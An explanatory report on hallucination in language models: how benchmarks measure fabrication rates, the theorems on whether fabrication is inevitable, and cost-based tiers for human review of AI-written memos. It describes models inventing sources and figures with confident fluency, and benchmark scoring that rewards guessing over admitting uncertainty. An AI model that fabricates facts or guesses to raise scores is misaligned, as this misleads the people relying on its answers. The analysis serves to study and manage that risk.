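# Designing AI workflows that assume a share of outputs contain fabricated information

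## What counts as fabricated, and how the share is measured

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated writing tools, produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. Much of that text is accurate, but some of it is invented, such as a court case that never took place, a quotation nobody said, or a percentage that didn't come from any survey. Researchers usually call this hallucination. The invented parts sound as fluent and confident as the accurate ones, so a reader cannot tell them apart by tone.

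An organisation that uses such text passes it through a workflow, the series of steps between a request and a released document. It can design the workflow on the assumption that some share of the outputs will contain fabricated information. Managers of a bolt factory similarly expect some bolts to be defective. They estimate the defect rate, decide how many bolts to inspect based on what a defective one would cost, and count the bolts that customers return.

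Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, recommends assuming that language models will sometimes fabricate, and aiming for detection, containment and human validation rather than perfect accuracy. Cossio bases this on a theoretical argument that fabrication is inevitable, which other researchers dispute. The assumption is justified even if they are right, because the rate is above zero today and nobody can tell in advance which outputs contain fabrications.

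### Fabrication and other kinds of error

Two teams can report different hallucination rates for the same text because "hallucination" has no settled definition. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*, for example, counts omitted requirements and formatting errors as "faithful hallucinations". A narrower term, "fabricated claim", is more useful for designing checks. It means a specific statement, source, quotation or figure that a model invented and presented as fact.

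Suppose a model writes a memo on the heat-pump market and cites a survey of 1,200 installers that does not exist. That claim is fabricated. The same memo might also give a subsidy rate that was correct until the government changed it last year. That is an outdated fact, which a more recent source would correct. The model might add two correct sales figures wrongly, a reasoning slip that recalculating would expose. Or it might misread a real industry report it was given and state that sales rose by 4% when they fell by 4%, a mistake anyone who opens the report can see. The invented survey is harder to check, because the checker has to establish that it does not exist.

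Cossio's taxonomy has similar categories, with separate headings for fabricated entities, temporal errors and logical inconsistencies. Cossio also makes two broader distinctions that matter for measurement. The first is between factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world, and faithfulness, which is whether it keeps to the text the user supplied. The second is between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, and extrinsic ones, which conflict with the training data or with reality. Cossio's example of an intrinsic hallucination is a summary stating that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the supplied article stated that the regulator approved it in 2019.

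Checkers can't tell from a wrong, uncited figure alone whether the model made it up or garbled something from its training data. They therefore have to classify errors by what they can find. If they find no source for the claim, they record a fabrication, and if they find a source that gives a different number, they record a misreading. Almost no test will detect an invented figure that happens to be right. Most published benchmarks count wrong or unsupported output without making these distinctions, so their "hallucination rates" are proxies for the fabrication rate, which is the share of claims, answers or documents that contain fabricated information before any check.

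### Recall without documents

The first kind of benchmark tests closed-book recall, in which the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or search. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built such a test, *AA-Omniscience*, at Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. They generated 6,000 questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software engineering, and aimed to make them hard enough that only an expert in the field would know the answer. They told each model to answer only if confident, since abstaining was better than being wrong.

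A second model then grades every response against a reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and an admission of uncertainty counts as not attempted. With c, p, i and a for the number of responses in those four grades, Jackson and colleagues define three measures:

- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
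- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how a model behaves when it lacks the right answer, but people often misread it as the share of all the model's statements that are false.

Artificial Analysis has since revised the test. It says version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, leaves out those that had become so easy that they no longer separated models, and produces scores that are not directly comparable with the old ones. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon (High) had the lowest hallucination rate of the models named in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46.

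Those two figures for Claude Fable 5.1 can be used to calculate how often it gave a wrong answer when it didn't give a correct one. The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, so the model answered 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions wrong. It did not answer 32% correctly, and 22 / 32 is about 69%, though rounding in the published scores could move this to anywhere between about 65% and 73%. The model with the most correct answers on the list therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly two out of three of the questions it failed to get right.

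Someone who receives the model's answers would probably also want to know what share of its definite answers are wrong. Excluding partial answers, that share is 22 out of 90, or about 24%. The same algebra works for Gemini 4 Carbon (High), which had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. Asterisks in the table mark values derived from the published ones.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) |
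|---|---|---|
| Correct, of all questions | 68% | about 59%* |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 22%* | about 5%* |
| Wrong, of responses not correct | about 69%* | 11% |
| Wrong, of answers either right or wrong | about 24%* | about 7%* |

A single test run thus gives at least three defensible hallucination rates for Claude Fable 5.1: 22%, 24% and 69%. A rate is nearly useless for planning unless its denominator is stated.

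A model can also have a low hallucination rate because it often declines to answer. Artificial Analysis lists the three highest net scores as 54, 48 and 46, and Gemini 4 Argon is not among them, so its net score is at most 46. Combined with its 4% hallucination rate, that implies an accuracy of at most about 48%. Argon therefore failed to give the right answer to at least half the questions, and in nearly all of those cases it declined to answer or gave a partial answer. This is good behaviour if someone else can fill the gaps, but less good if the job requires an answer every time. Jackson and colleagues concede that the net score has a related weakness, because a model that refused every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

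The best net score in that first round, in November 2025, was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. GPT-5 (high) got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, which means it gave wrong answers to about half of all questions. The top score a year later was 54, on a different question set. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on that set than on the original, so the improvement is real, but the difference between the two scores doesn't measure its size. Both rounds used questions chosen to be difficult, so a model that gets 22% of them wrong will not necessarily get 22% of the statements in an ordinary memo wrong.

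### Faithfulness to a supplied text

In much office work, the model writes from documents it is given rather than from recall. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's instructions. A natural test for fabrication is then whether the output stays within those documents.

Vectara, a company that sells RAG and hallucination-detection software, has run a public leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. It asks each model for a short summary of each article, using only the information in the passage, with no inference or outside knowledge. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, then scores each summary between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the percentage of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara excludes refusals from this calculation but publishes each model's answer rate beside it, so readers can see whether a model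 may have lowered its hallucination rate by declining difficult articles.

In November 2025 Vectara replaced its original 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). About half are complex texts, such as a passage from a processor chip's reference manual. Measured rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released as a far stronger reasoner, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all above 10%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are more useful for understanding the measure than for choosing a model.

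The two benchmarks rank models differently. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, at 48%, but in the same month the model was well behind the leaders on Vectara's leaderboard. Declining to answer when a fact is unknown and staying faithful to a supplied document appear to be different abilities, so a buyer who relies on one leaderboard may choose a model that does poorly on the other.

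A faithfulness test passes a summary that repeats a falsehood from the supplied article. Under a strict reading of Vectara's instructions, it also fails a summary that adds a true fact the model learned in training. Each summary is flagged or passed as a whole, so one with a single unsupported detail counts the same as one with five.

Then there is the judge. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Vectara's researchers and their co-authors

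 acknowledge that purpose-built detectors and language models acting as judges both still struggle to identify hallucinations accurately. An invented case shows how much this can matter. Take 1,000 summaries of which 50 really contain something unsupported. A detector that catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones will flag 40 of the first group and about 48 of the second. The published rate would be close to 9% when the true one is 5%, and more than half of the flagged summaries would be fine.

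*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) also introduces an alternative judge, FaithJudge, a language model that sees annotated examples before it grades. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports FaithJudge hallucination rates for twelve selected models, ranging from 6.26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

### The share as a planning assumption

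"A fixed share" of fabricated output is therefore shorthand for a rate that varies with the model, the task and the subject. On the same 3,000 questions and with the same formula, the rate was 4% for one leading system and about 69% for another. Vectara found higher rates for longer and more complex articles. In the first AA-Omniscience results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health.

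A planner needs a starting estimate of the share of outputs that contain fabricated information. The estimate holds for one model doing one kind of work on one mix of questions, and a change in any of these is a reason to estimate again. Published benchmarks can suggest where fabrication is likely, but they cannot supply the estimate, because a typical business document mixes recall, supplied sources and calculation in proportions that no benchmark reproduces.

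### From claims to documents

In this made-up example, a firm issues 1,000 research memos a month. Each memo contains 20 checkable claims, meaning claims that someone could confirm or refute against a source or a calculation. If 2% of claims are fabricated before any check, that is 400 of the month's 20,000 claims.

The firm's clients receive memos, though, and a memo with one invented source in it is a bad memo. If f is the fabrication rate per claim and n the number of claims in a document, and if errors are independent (one fabricated claim makes another in the same memo neither more nor less likely), then

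Share of documents with at least one fabricated claim = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Each claim has a 0.98 probability of being sound, so the probability that all 20 claims in a memo are sound is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. A fabrication rate of 2% per claim therefore means that about 33% of the memos, or about 332 a month, contain at least one fabrication. About 272 of these contain exactly one, 53 contain two, and 7 contain three or more.

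The share of affected documents rises with the number of claims in each. At the same 2% per claim, about 10% of five-claim notes and about 87% of 100-claim reports would be affected. To get the share of affected memos down to 1%, the firm would need a rate per claim of about 0.05%, which is 10 fabricated claims a month, down from 400.

Some evaluators count by document. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a legal AI company, in which a single material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. Vectara's rate is also per document, so it must be converted before it can be compared with a rate per claim. If 10% of summaries contain an unsupported statement and each summary makes ten claims, the rate per claim is only about 1%, assuming independence.

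The weakest assumption in this arithmetic is that fabricated claims occur independently. They may well cluster, for instance when a topic is obscure or when the software fetched the wrong documents. With the same 2% average, the 400 fabricated claims could in principle fill 20 entirely fabricated memos or appear one each in 400 memos.

A milder version is more plausible. Suppose that 900 of the memos cover familiar ground, with 1% of claims fabricated, and 100 cover obscure subjects, with 11%. The total is still 400 fabricated claims, but the number of affected memos falls from 332 to about 254, and the 100 obscure memos contain 220 of the fabricated claims. A firm that can recognise those memos in advance could review more than half of its fabrications by checking one memo in ten. If fabrications occurred independently at the same rate in every memo, checking 100 memos would reach only 40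 of them.

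## Why fabrication is called structural, and who disagrees

The memo firm's rate of 2% of claims is an assumption. Researchers who call fabrication structural believe next year's model won't bring the rate down to zero, as the firm's managers might hope. They think fabrication follows from how developers train and score language models, or from limits on what any such model can do, so nobody can find and fix it like an ordinary software bug. But their reasons differ widely, and some of the researchers who proved the best-known theorems deny that fabrication is inevitable.

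### Facts that appear once or never

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, producing what researchers call a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and, ideally, indicates when it lacks an answer. The statistical argument concerns base models.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) examines whether a model would still produce false statements under ideal conditions, such as training text without errors. The answer depends on arbitrary facts that can't be inferred from a pattern, such as a stranger's birthday. If the training text omits the birthday, the model can still produce a plausible date, but nothing it has learned favours the right one.

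They proved that a calibrated model fabricates at roughly the rate of the "missing mass", the probability that the next statement from the source of the training text is one the training text doesn't contain. A model is calibrated in this sense if the probabilities it gives to statements match, on average, how often such statements occur in the source. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, set out the proof's two main assumptions: true statements are a tiny fraction of all plausible ones, and every statement missing from the training text is equally likely to be true.

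*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) presents a more general version. It covers models that take prompts and can decline to answer, and it links generating text to the simpler task of classifying text as valid or invalid.

Take a set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are errors. Now make a test in which half the items are valid texts, appearing as often as they do in the training source, and the other half are errors picked at random. A base model can take this test without any further training. If it gives a text a probability above 1/E, that counts as a verdict of "valid", and any lower probability counts as "invalid". Kalai and colleagues prove that

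Share of generated texts that are errors ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and the total probability the source gives to them.

The factor of 2 arises because the E possible errors together make up only half of the test, so each one makes up 1/(2E). If the model accepts an error as valid, it generates that error with a probability above 1/E. Each wrong acceptance therefore counts at least twice as much in generation as in the test. Wrong rejections have a less direct effect. If the source often produces texts that the model considers improbable, a calibrated model must generate improbable texts equally often, and most of those are errors because errors far outnumber valid texts.

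The bound is very tight for a single birthday. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. One date is valid and 364 are errors, so the threshold is 1/364. No date's probability is above the threshold, so δ is zero and the model rejects every date, including the right one. It therefore gets half the test wrong, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

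The link to classification also explains why language models rarely misspell words. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to separate valid from invalid spellings. Other errors occur because a particular model is bad at a task. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of the *Nature* article, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons step by step, counted correctly. Better models can avoid such errors, but they cannot work out an arbitrary fact missing from their training text.

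Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training data with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, which uses the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If many facts appear only once in a sample, many others are probably missing from it. They find that a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least this share, less some corrections. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

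With s for the share of facts that appear once and N for the number of training examples, the full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

Error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, with s at 20%, E at 364 and a perfectly calibrated model, the bound is about 18% for 100 million training examples but only about 8% for one million, so 20% is an approximation for very large training sets. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly s, so the bound isn't needlessly pessimistic.

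If the argument is right, models should make more errors on facts that appear rarely in their training data. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, since these appear over and over, but a date that appears in only one obituary is much riskier. Kalai and colleagues point out an exception. Published books and articles tend to appear in many places, so few of them should be one-off facts, yet models are notorious for inventing references. They suggest that a neural network stores titles less well than a database would. The memo firm therefore can't safely cite even a well-known source from a model's memory.

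Das and Srivastava show that, under the two assumptions above, a model cannot avoid fabrication just by being badly calibrated, even though the bound contains δ. Any model that sometimes produces statements outside its training data will almost certainly produce false ones. If it spreads its probability over many unseen statements, most of them are false because true statements are rare. If it concentrates on a few, it has no basis for choosing the true ones. Their proof relies heavily on the assumption that nothing distinguishes an unseen truth from an unseen falsehood. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can be right about a sum it has never seen. They also note that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce fabrication even if the model still goes beyond its training data.

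### Scoring that rewards guessing

Firms mostly buy models that have been through post-training, which reduces fabrication. An argument about base models therefore can't explain why the models firms buy still fabricate. Kalai and colleagues attribute the remaining fabrication to how developers score their models.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but under its grading instructions "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer that contained fabrications.

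They also ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, scored higher on accuracy but gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the newer one.

| Share of SimpleQA questions | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Not answered | 2.6% | 63.2% |

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, a guess is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). With a penalty of 3 points, for example, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. The net score that Artificial Analysis uses has a penalty of 1, so the threshold is 50%.

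Guessing provably maximises this kind of score, but there is only indirect evidence of how much developers shape their models to raise such scores. Kalai and colleagues found that a simple consistency check made four leading models give fewer wrong answers but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have rejected the check.

If they are right, the fabrication rate depends partly on what developers choose to reward. The wide range of rates on AA-Omniscience is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess because, as Kalai and colleagues note in the preprint, accuracy scoring still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer.

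### A truth that contradicts every model

The broadest claim that fabrication is inevitable comes from computability theory, the study of what computers can and cannot calculate. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) define hallucination as any difference between a model's output and that of a "ground truth" function, which assigns exactly one correct answer to every possible input. They prove that for any list of models a computer could generate, there is some ground truth function on which every model in the list hallucinates.

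The proof uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor invented to compare the sizes of infinite sets. Suppose three models answer three yes-or-no questions. The proof would construct the ground truth by reversing the first model's answer to question 1, the second model's answer to question 2 and the third model's answer to question 3.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
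| Model A | **yes** | yes | no |
| Model B | no | **no** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **yes** |
| Constructed truth | no | yes | no |

Each model now has at least one wrong answer. The same procedure works for an infinite list of models and questions, and the list can include every stage of every model's training, so more training doesn't help. In a stronger version, Xu and colleagues choose the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list. Each model then answers infinitely many questions incorrectly.

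The proof doesn't depend on a model's design or training data, but very little about any particular question follows from it. Xu and colleagues show that there is a ground truth the models get wrong, but they don't show that the real world is such a ground truth. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the proof and acknowledges that it presumes a ground truth defined outside the list of models. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) gives the example of asking a model for a grammatical sentence that it can't generate, which the memo firm's clients don't do. Any sentence the model produces is wrong, and the paper counts a refusal as a failure too.

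Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem but deny that it explains any practical problem. They argue that a set of inputs can be infinite and still almost never come up. Suppose half of all prompts are one character long, a quarter are two, an eighth are three, and so on. A model that fails on every prompt longer than 20 characters fails on infinitely many prompts, but only about one in a million prompts that users send would be that long.

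They also prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good training data, a suitable algorithm and some prior knowledge of input lengths. They conclude that if a real system fabricates often, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not computability.

This answers Xu and colleagues, but it doesn't mean fabrication can be eliminated. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how answers to different questions relate. Without such a relation, a model can't infer answers it hasn't seen, so "enough" data would presumably have to cover nearly everything users ask. They also say their result doesn't address the situation Kalai and Vempala studied, which they describe as one where the training data and the real world differ. Facts that appear in no training text therefore remain a problem.

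### Questions nobody anticipated

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, also concludes that hallucination is inevitable but doesn't think the computability proof justifies that conclusion. He objects that the proof treats every error as a hallucination, including errors that arise only because the standard of truth is defined to make the model wrong. He also objects that it needs infinitely many inputs, although real inputs and outputs have limited length, and that it allows only one correct answer per question, so even "I don't know" counts as wrong.

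Bowen Xu's own argument is about generalisation, which is how a model applies what it has learned to new cases. He distinguishes false memorisation, where a model contradicts something in its training data, from false generalisation, where it extends a pattern to a case that doesn't fit. Developers can in principle correct false memorisation, because the training data is finite and contains the right answer. They can't rule out false generalisation if the future may differ from the past and users may bring unforeseen tasks. Xu calls this condition the open-world assumption and illustrates it with Bertrand Russell's turkey, which is fed at the same time every day and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered.

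He agrees with Suzuki and colleagues that hallucination can become rare when questions resemble the training data. For other questions, he recommends treating hallucination as a structural feature to tolerate. He also thinks a second model trained to detect hallucinations will not solve the problem, because the detector must generalise to new cases too.

This argument is closer to practical experience than the computability proof, but it is so general that it applies to people too, as Bowen Xu says. A human analyst can extend a pattern wrongly. The argument gives the memo firm a reason to expect some errors from anyone who writes about new subjects, but no reason to expect more from a language model than from an analyst.

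### Limited memory

The arguments from missing facts and unforeseen questions do not cover the case where the training data contains every fact that matters. In theory, a model could then memorise the true statements and reject everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) shows that the model will still fabricate if its memory is too small.

Guo and Li treat factual knowledge as a membership test. A few claims in a huge set of plausible ones are true, and the true ones follow no pattern. The model has to store information about the true claims in a limited number of bits and then give any claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. They prove that the minimum number of bits per fact depends on how different the scores for true claims are from the scores for false ones. They measure this difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way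 to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another.

In the simplest case, the model accepts every true claim and a share ε of the false ones. The minimum is then log₂(1/ε) bits per fact, which is about 6.6 bits for an ε of 1% and about 10 bits for 0.1%. Halving ε requires one more bit per fact. The theorem covers the limit where true claims are vanishingly rare, and in that limit no finite number of bits per fact brings ε to zero.

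Even a small ε can mean many false claims. If a billion plausible claims include a million true ones, a model that accepts 1% of the false ones accepts about 10 million, or ten for every true claim. That is how many false claims the model would endorse if asked about each one, not how often its own statements are false.

Guo and Li find that, under the loss function they study, a model with limited memory does best by giving all true claims high confidence. Most false claims then get zero confidence, but the rest get the same confidence as the true ones, so a confidence threshold can't separate those false claims from the facts. Guo and Li saw the same tendency in small models they trained on random strings and in larger ones they fine-tuned on made-up identification numbers and real ISBNs.

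Guo and Li argue that even in models with billions of parameters, arbitrary facts compete for memory with grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge, which do more to improve the model's predictions. They add that the model's memory no longer limits the system if it can look facts up in an outside source. Filtering the outputs of the model alone is a weaker remedy, because a stricter filter also rejects more true claims.

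### Can a model simply decline?

Kalai and colleagues do not consider fabrication permanent, although people often cite their theorems as proof that it is. In *Nature*, they call it an unintended result of training and evaluation "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". A section of their 2025 preprint begins "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models." OpenAI's web article about the preprint, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), states that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Three of the four authors work or used to work for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the problem being fixable, although that has no bearing on the proofs.

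Their counterexample is a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it answers "I don't know" to anything they don't cover, so it never fabricates. It doesn't violate the bound because it is very badly calibrated in the theorem's sense, which makes δ so large that the bound no longer requires any errors.

The counterexample refutes the claim that no language model can avoid fabrication, but it doesn't show that a useful model can. Bowen Xu argues that a machine that answers only what it has memorised is no better than a traditional database search. For example, a machine given 1 + 1 = 2 and x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer 1 × 2 instead of replying that it doesn't know.

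A more useful model would answer when it is likely to be right and abstain otherwise. OpenAI argues that this can be easier than getting the answers right. A small model with no Māori can decline any question in Māori, whereas a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Guo and Li give a reason to doubt that this works for arbitrary facts. To abstain at the right moments, a model must store a record of which facts it has learned, which also takes memory. The Māori example concerns a whole subject that the model lacks, while errors in a research memo tend to involve single facts within a subject that the model covers fairly well. Guo and Li's result therefore seems more relevant to research memos, at least for a model without search.

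The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. OpenAI concedes that its own models still hallucinate and that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can determine. Bowen Xu concedes that models can avoid many supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know". They still dispute how much usefulness a model would have to give up to stop fabricating, and none of the theorems settles that for a commercial system.

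### What a designer can infer

A number from the statistical argument, such as the 20% in the birthday example, would be a poor planning rate because it describes a calibrated base model answering questions about arbitrary facts from memory. The memo firm uses a model that has been through post-training, which can make it less calibrated, and that may search the web, read supplied documents and decline to answer. Any of these can move its fabrication rate far from the bound. The firm also doesn't know how often the facts in its memos appear in the training data, since developers of commercial models rarely publish that information.

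The computability proof doesn't establish how often a model fabricates. The rate could be half of all answers or one in a billion. Cossio, who bases the case for managing fabrication on this proof, also infers from it that models need outside help from retrieval systems and people. The advice is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the proof. A model combined with a database and a search program is still a computable system, so there is also a constructed truth on which the combination fails. The reason to add a database is that it contains facts the model lacks or has stored badly, which is an argument from statistics and memory.

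These results also don't support assuming a constant share of fabricated outputs. The bounds vary with how often facts appear in training, how much of the model's memory stores them and how readily the model abstains, all of which developers can change between versions.

The theorems are more useful for predicting where fabrications will occur. The firm should be more suspicious of a figure from a small local survey than of a national population total, because the survey probably appeared in few training texts or none. It should also be suspicious of exact dates, identification numbers and references, and worry less about grammar or facts that every textbook repeats. The theorems suggest where to look first, but they don't show how many of the firm's 400 fabricated claims a month are of each kind.

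A workflow that assumes some fabrication needs only the claim that no system the firm can buy today to write its memos has a fabrication rate of zero. The firm can test that claim, whereas the broader claim that no possible system could reach zero remains in dispute. A lookup table that refuses every question it has no entry for could have a rate of zero, but it couldn't write the memos. No model that Artificial Analysis named had a hallucination rate of zero, and all four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested in February 2026 gave wrong answers. Even allowing for the difficulty of the questions, these results make zero an implausible starting assumption.

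The choice between the two claims affects how long the checks should last. If fabrication were inevitable at a substantial rate, the firm could make its checks permanent. The theorems don't establish that, so the firm should base its checks on the measured rate and reconsider them when the rate changes. If a new model reduced the share of memos containing fabrications to about 1%, the firm might reasonably stop having a person check every routine memo, while still checking any that a client was about to rely on to spend millions.

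## Matching the amount of checking to the stakes

If the memo firm paid someone $5 a claim to check all 20,000 claims it issues each month, it would spend $100,000. A reviewer who catches 70% of fabrications would find 280 of the 400, at a cost of about $357 each. That expense is worthwhile if a released fabrication usually costs a client thousands of dollars, but not if it usually wastes ten minutes of someone's time. The firm's memos contain claims of both kinds, so equal checking would check some too much and others too little.

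### When a review pays for itself

Whether to review a single claim depends on four quantities:

- q, the probability that the claim is right
- L, the loss if the claim is wrong and the firm releases it
- c, the cost of a review
- m, the share of wrong claims that the reviewer misses

The firm can estimate q from past error rates or the model's own uncertainty, and m by testing reviewers on known errors. If it releases the claim unchecked, its expected loss is (1 − q)L. If it pays for a review, it spends c and still has an expected loss of (1 − q)mL from errors the reviewer misses. Review is therefore cheaper when

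(1 − q)(1 − m)L > c

The firm should review a claim if its probability of being wrong, 1 − q, is above c / ((1 − m)L). The table applies this rule to a claim with a 2% risk of being wrong, assuming that a review costs $5 and the reviewer misses 30% of errors.

| | L = $1,000 | L = $50 |
|---|---|---|
| Review if the risk of error is above | about 0.7% | about 14% |
| Expected cost of releasing the claim | $20 | $1 |
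| Expected cost of reviewing it | $11 | $5.30 |

The firm should review the claim if $1,000 is at stake and release it if $50 is at stake, even though it is equally likely to be wrong in both cases.

Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a similar rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar assumes that an item has a fixed probability r of being wrong after review, however likely it was to be wrong before. Review then pays when

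q < 1 − r − c/L

This matches the first rule if r equals (1 − q)m, which is 0.6% for the claim in the table. But if r stays at 0.6% for every claim, the threshold for a $1,000 loss rises from 0.7% to 1.1%, and reviewing a claim with a 0.3% risk would double that risk to 0.6%.

That can happen if reviewers sometimes change correct claims into wrong ones. If the reviewer does this to one correct claim in 500, the threshold under the first rule rises from 0.7% to about 1.0%. A fixed r is less plausible for risky claims, because a reviewer will presumably miss more errors in a batch where half the claims are wrong than in one where 1% are. Under either rule, no single confidence threshold suits every claim, as Lonkar points out.

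### Turning the rule into tiers

Few firms could estimate these quantities for each of 20,000 claims, but a firm can group similar tasks into tiers and set one policy for each tier. The next table shows how the memo firm might do this, with the same review cost and miss rate and a 2% risk of error throughout.

| Task | Loss if wrong | Expected cost if released | Expected cost if reviewed | Tier |
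|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reading note | $50 | $1 | $5.30 | Release |
| Background figure in a newsletter | $300 | $6 | $6.80 | Sample |
| Market estimate in a client memo | $1,000 | $20 | $11 | Review |
| Figure that sets the price of an acquisition | $100,000 | $2,000 | $605 | Do not automate |

Releasing the newsletter figure without review is slightly better at a 2% risk, but reviewing it would be better at 3%. Checking a random sample of such figures shows whether 2% is still a reasonable estimate, though it doesn't protect readers from the unchecked ones.

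Reviewing the acquisition figure is far better than releasing it unchecked, but still leaves an expected loss of $600. If an analyst can establish the figure for $40 and gets one in 1,000 wrong, the expected cost is $140, so the firm should give the job to the analyst.

The loss from a mistake depends on how easily someone can reverse it. A firm can correct a wrong figure on an internal web page the next morning, but it may not recover a payment sent to the wrong account. A task's tier therefore depends on how people will use the output. Lonkar gives the example of a date, which matters moderately in a search index but can be legally critical if it determines a filing deadline.

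The right amount of checking also depends on whose losses you count. Suppose a wrong claim costs the client $1,000 but costs the memo firm only $50 in goodwill. If the firm counts only its own loss, it will release the 2% claim that it would review if it counted the client's. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, a study of content moderation, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) treat the cost of an error as the business a moderation company would lose when customers left. That figure omits harm to anyone who sees a violent video that the system wrongly approved, unless that harm also drives customers away.

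The third consideration is how hard the output is to check. *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, an article by a consultant who sells help with this problem, plots tasks by the cost of an error and the cost of validation. Image generation is low on both, because mistakes usually matter little and can be spotted at a glance. The worst tasks are high on both. The article contains no data, but its two axes correspond to L and c.

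### Published schemes

Lonkar sorts the fields in a financial document into five classes, from cosmetic details to those that are critical for safety, compliance or the law. A system that reads the documents can then qualify for one of four levels of use:

1. Research only
2. Human-assisted use, in which a person verifies designated critical fields
3. Restricted automation, in which the system accepts only low-risk items without review
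4. Full automation within a defined scope

For a system to reach the top level, Lonkar requires statistical confidence that its true error rate is below a separate limit for each kind of critical field, such as amounts or account numbers. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is under 0.1%, a tester would need about 2,995 independent cases without an error. Few teams will have that many for a rare kind of document, so they may have to keep a person involved even if the system has made no mistakes. The scheme is theoretical, and Lonkar reports no results from using it.

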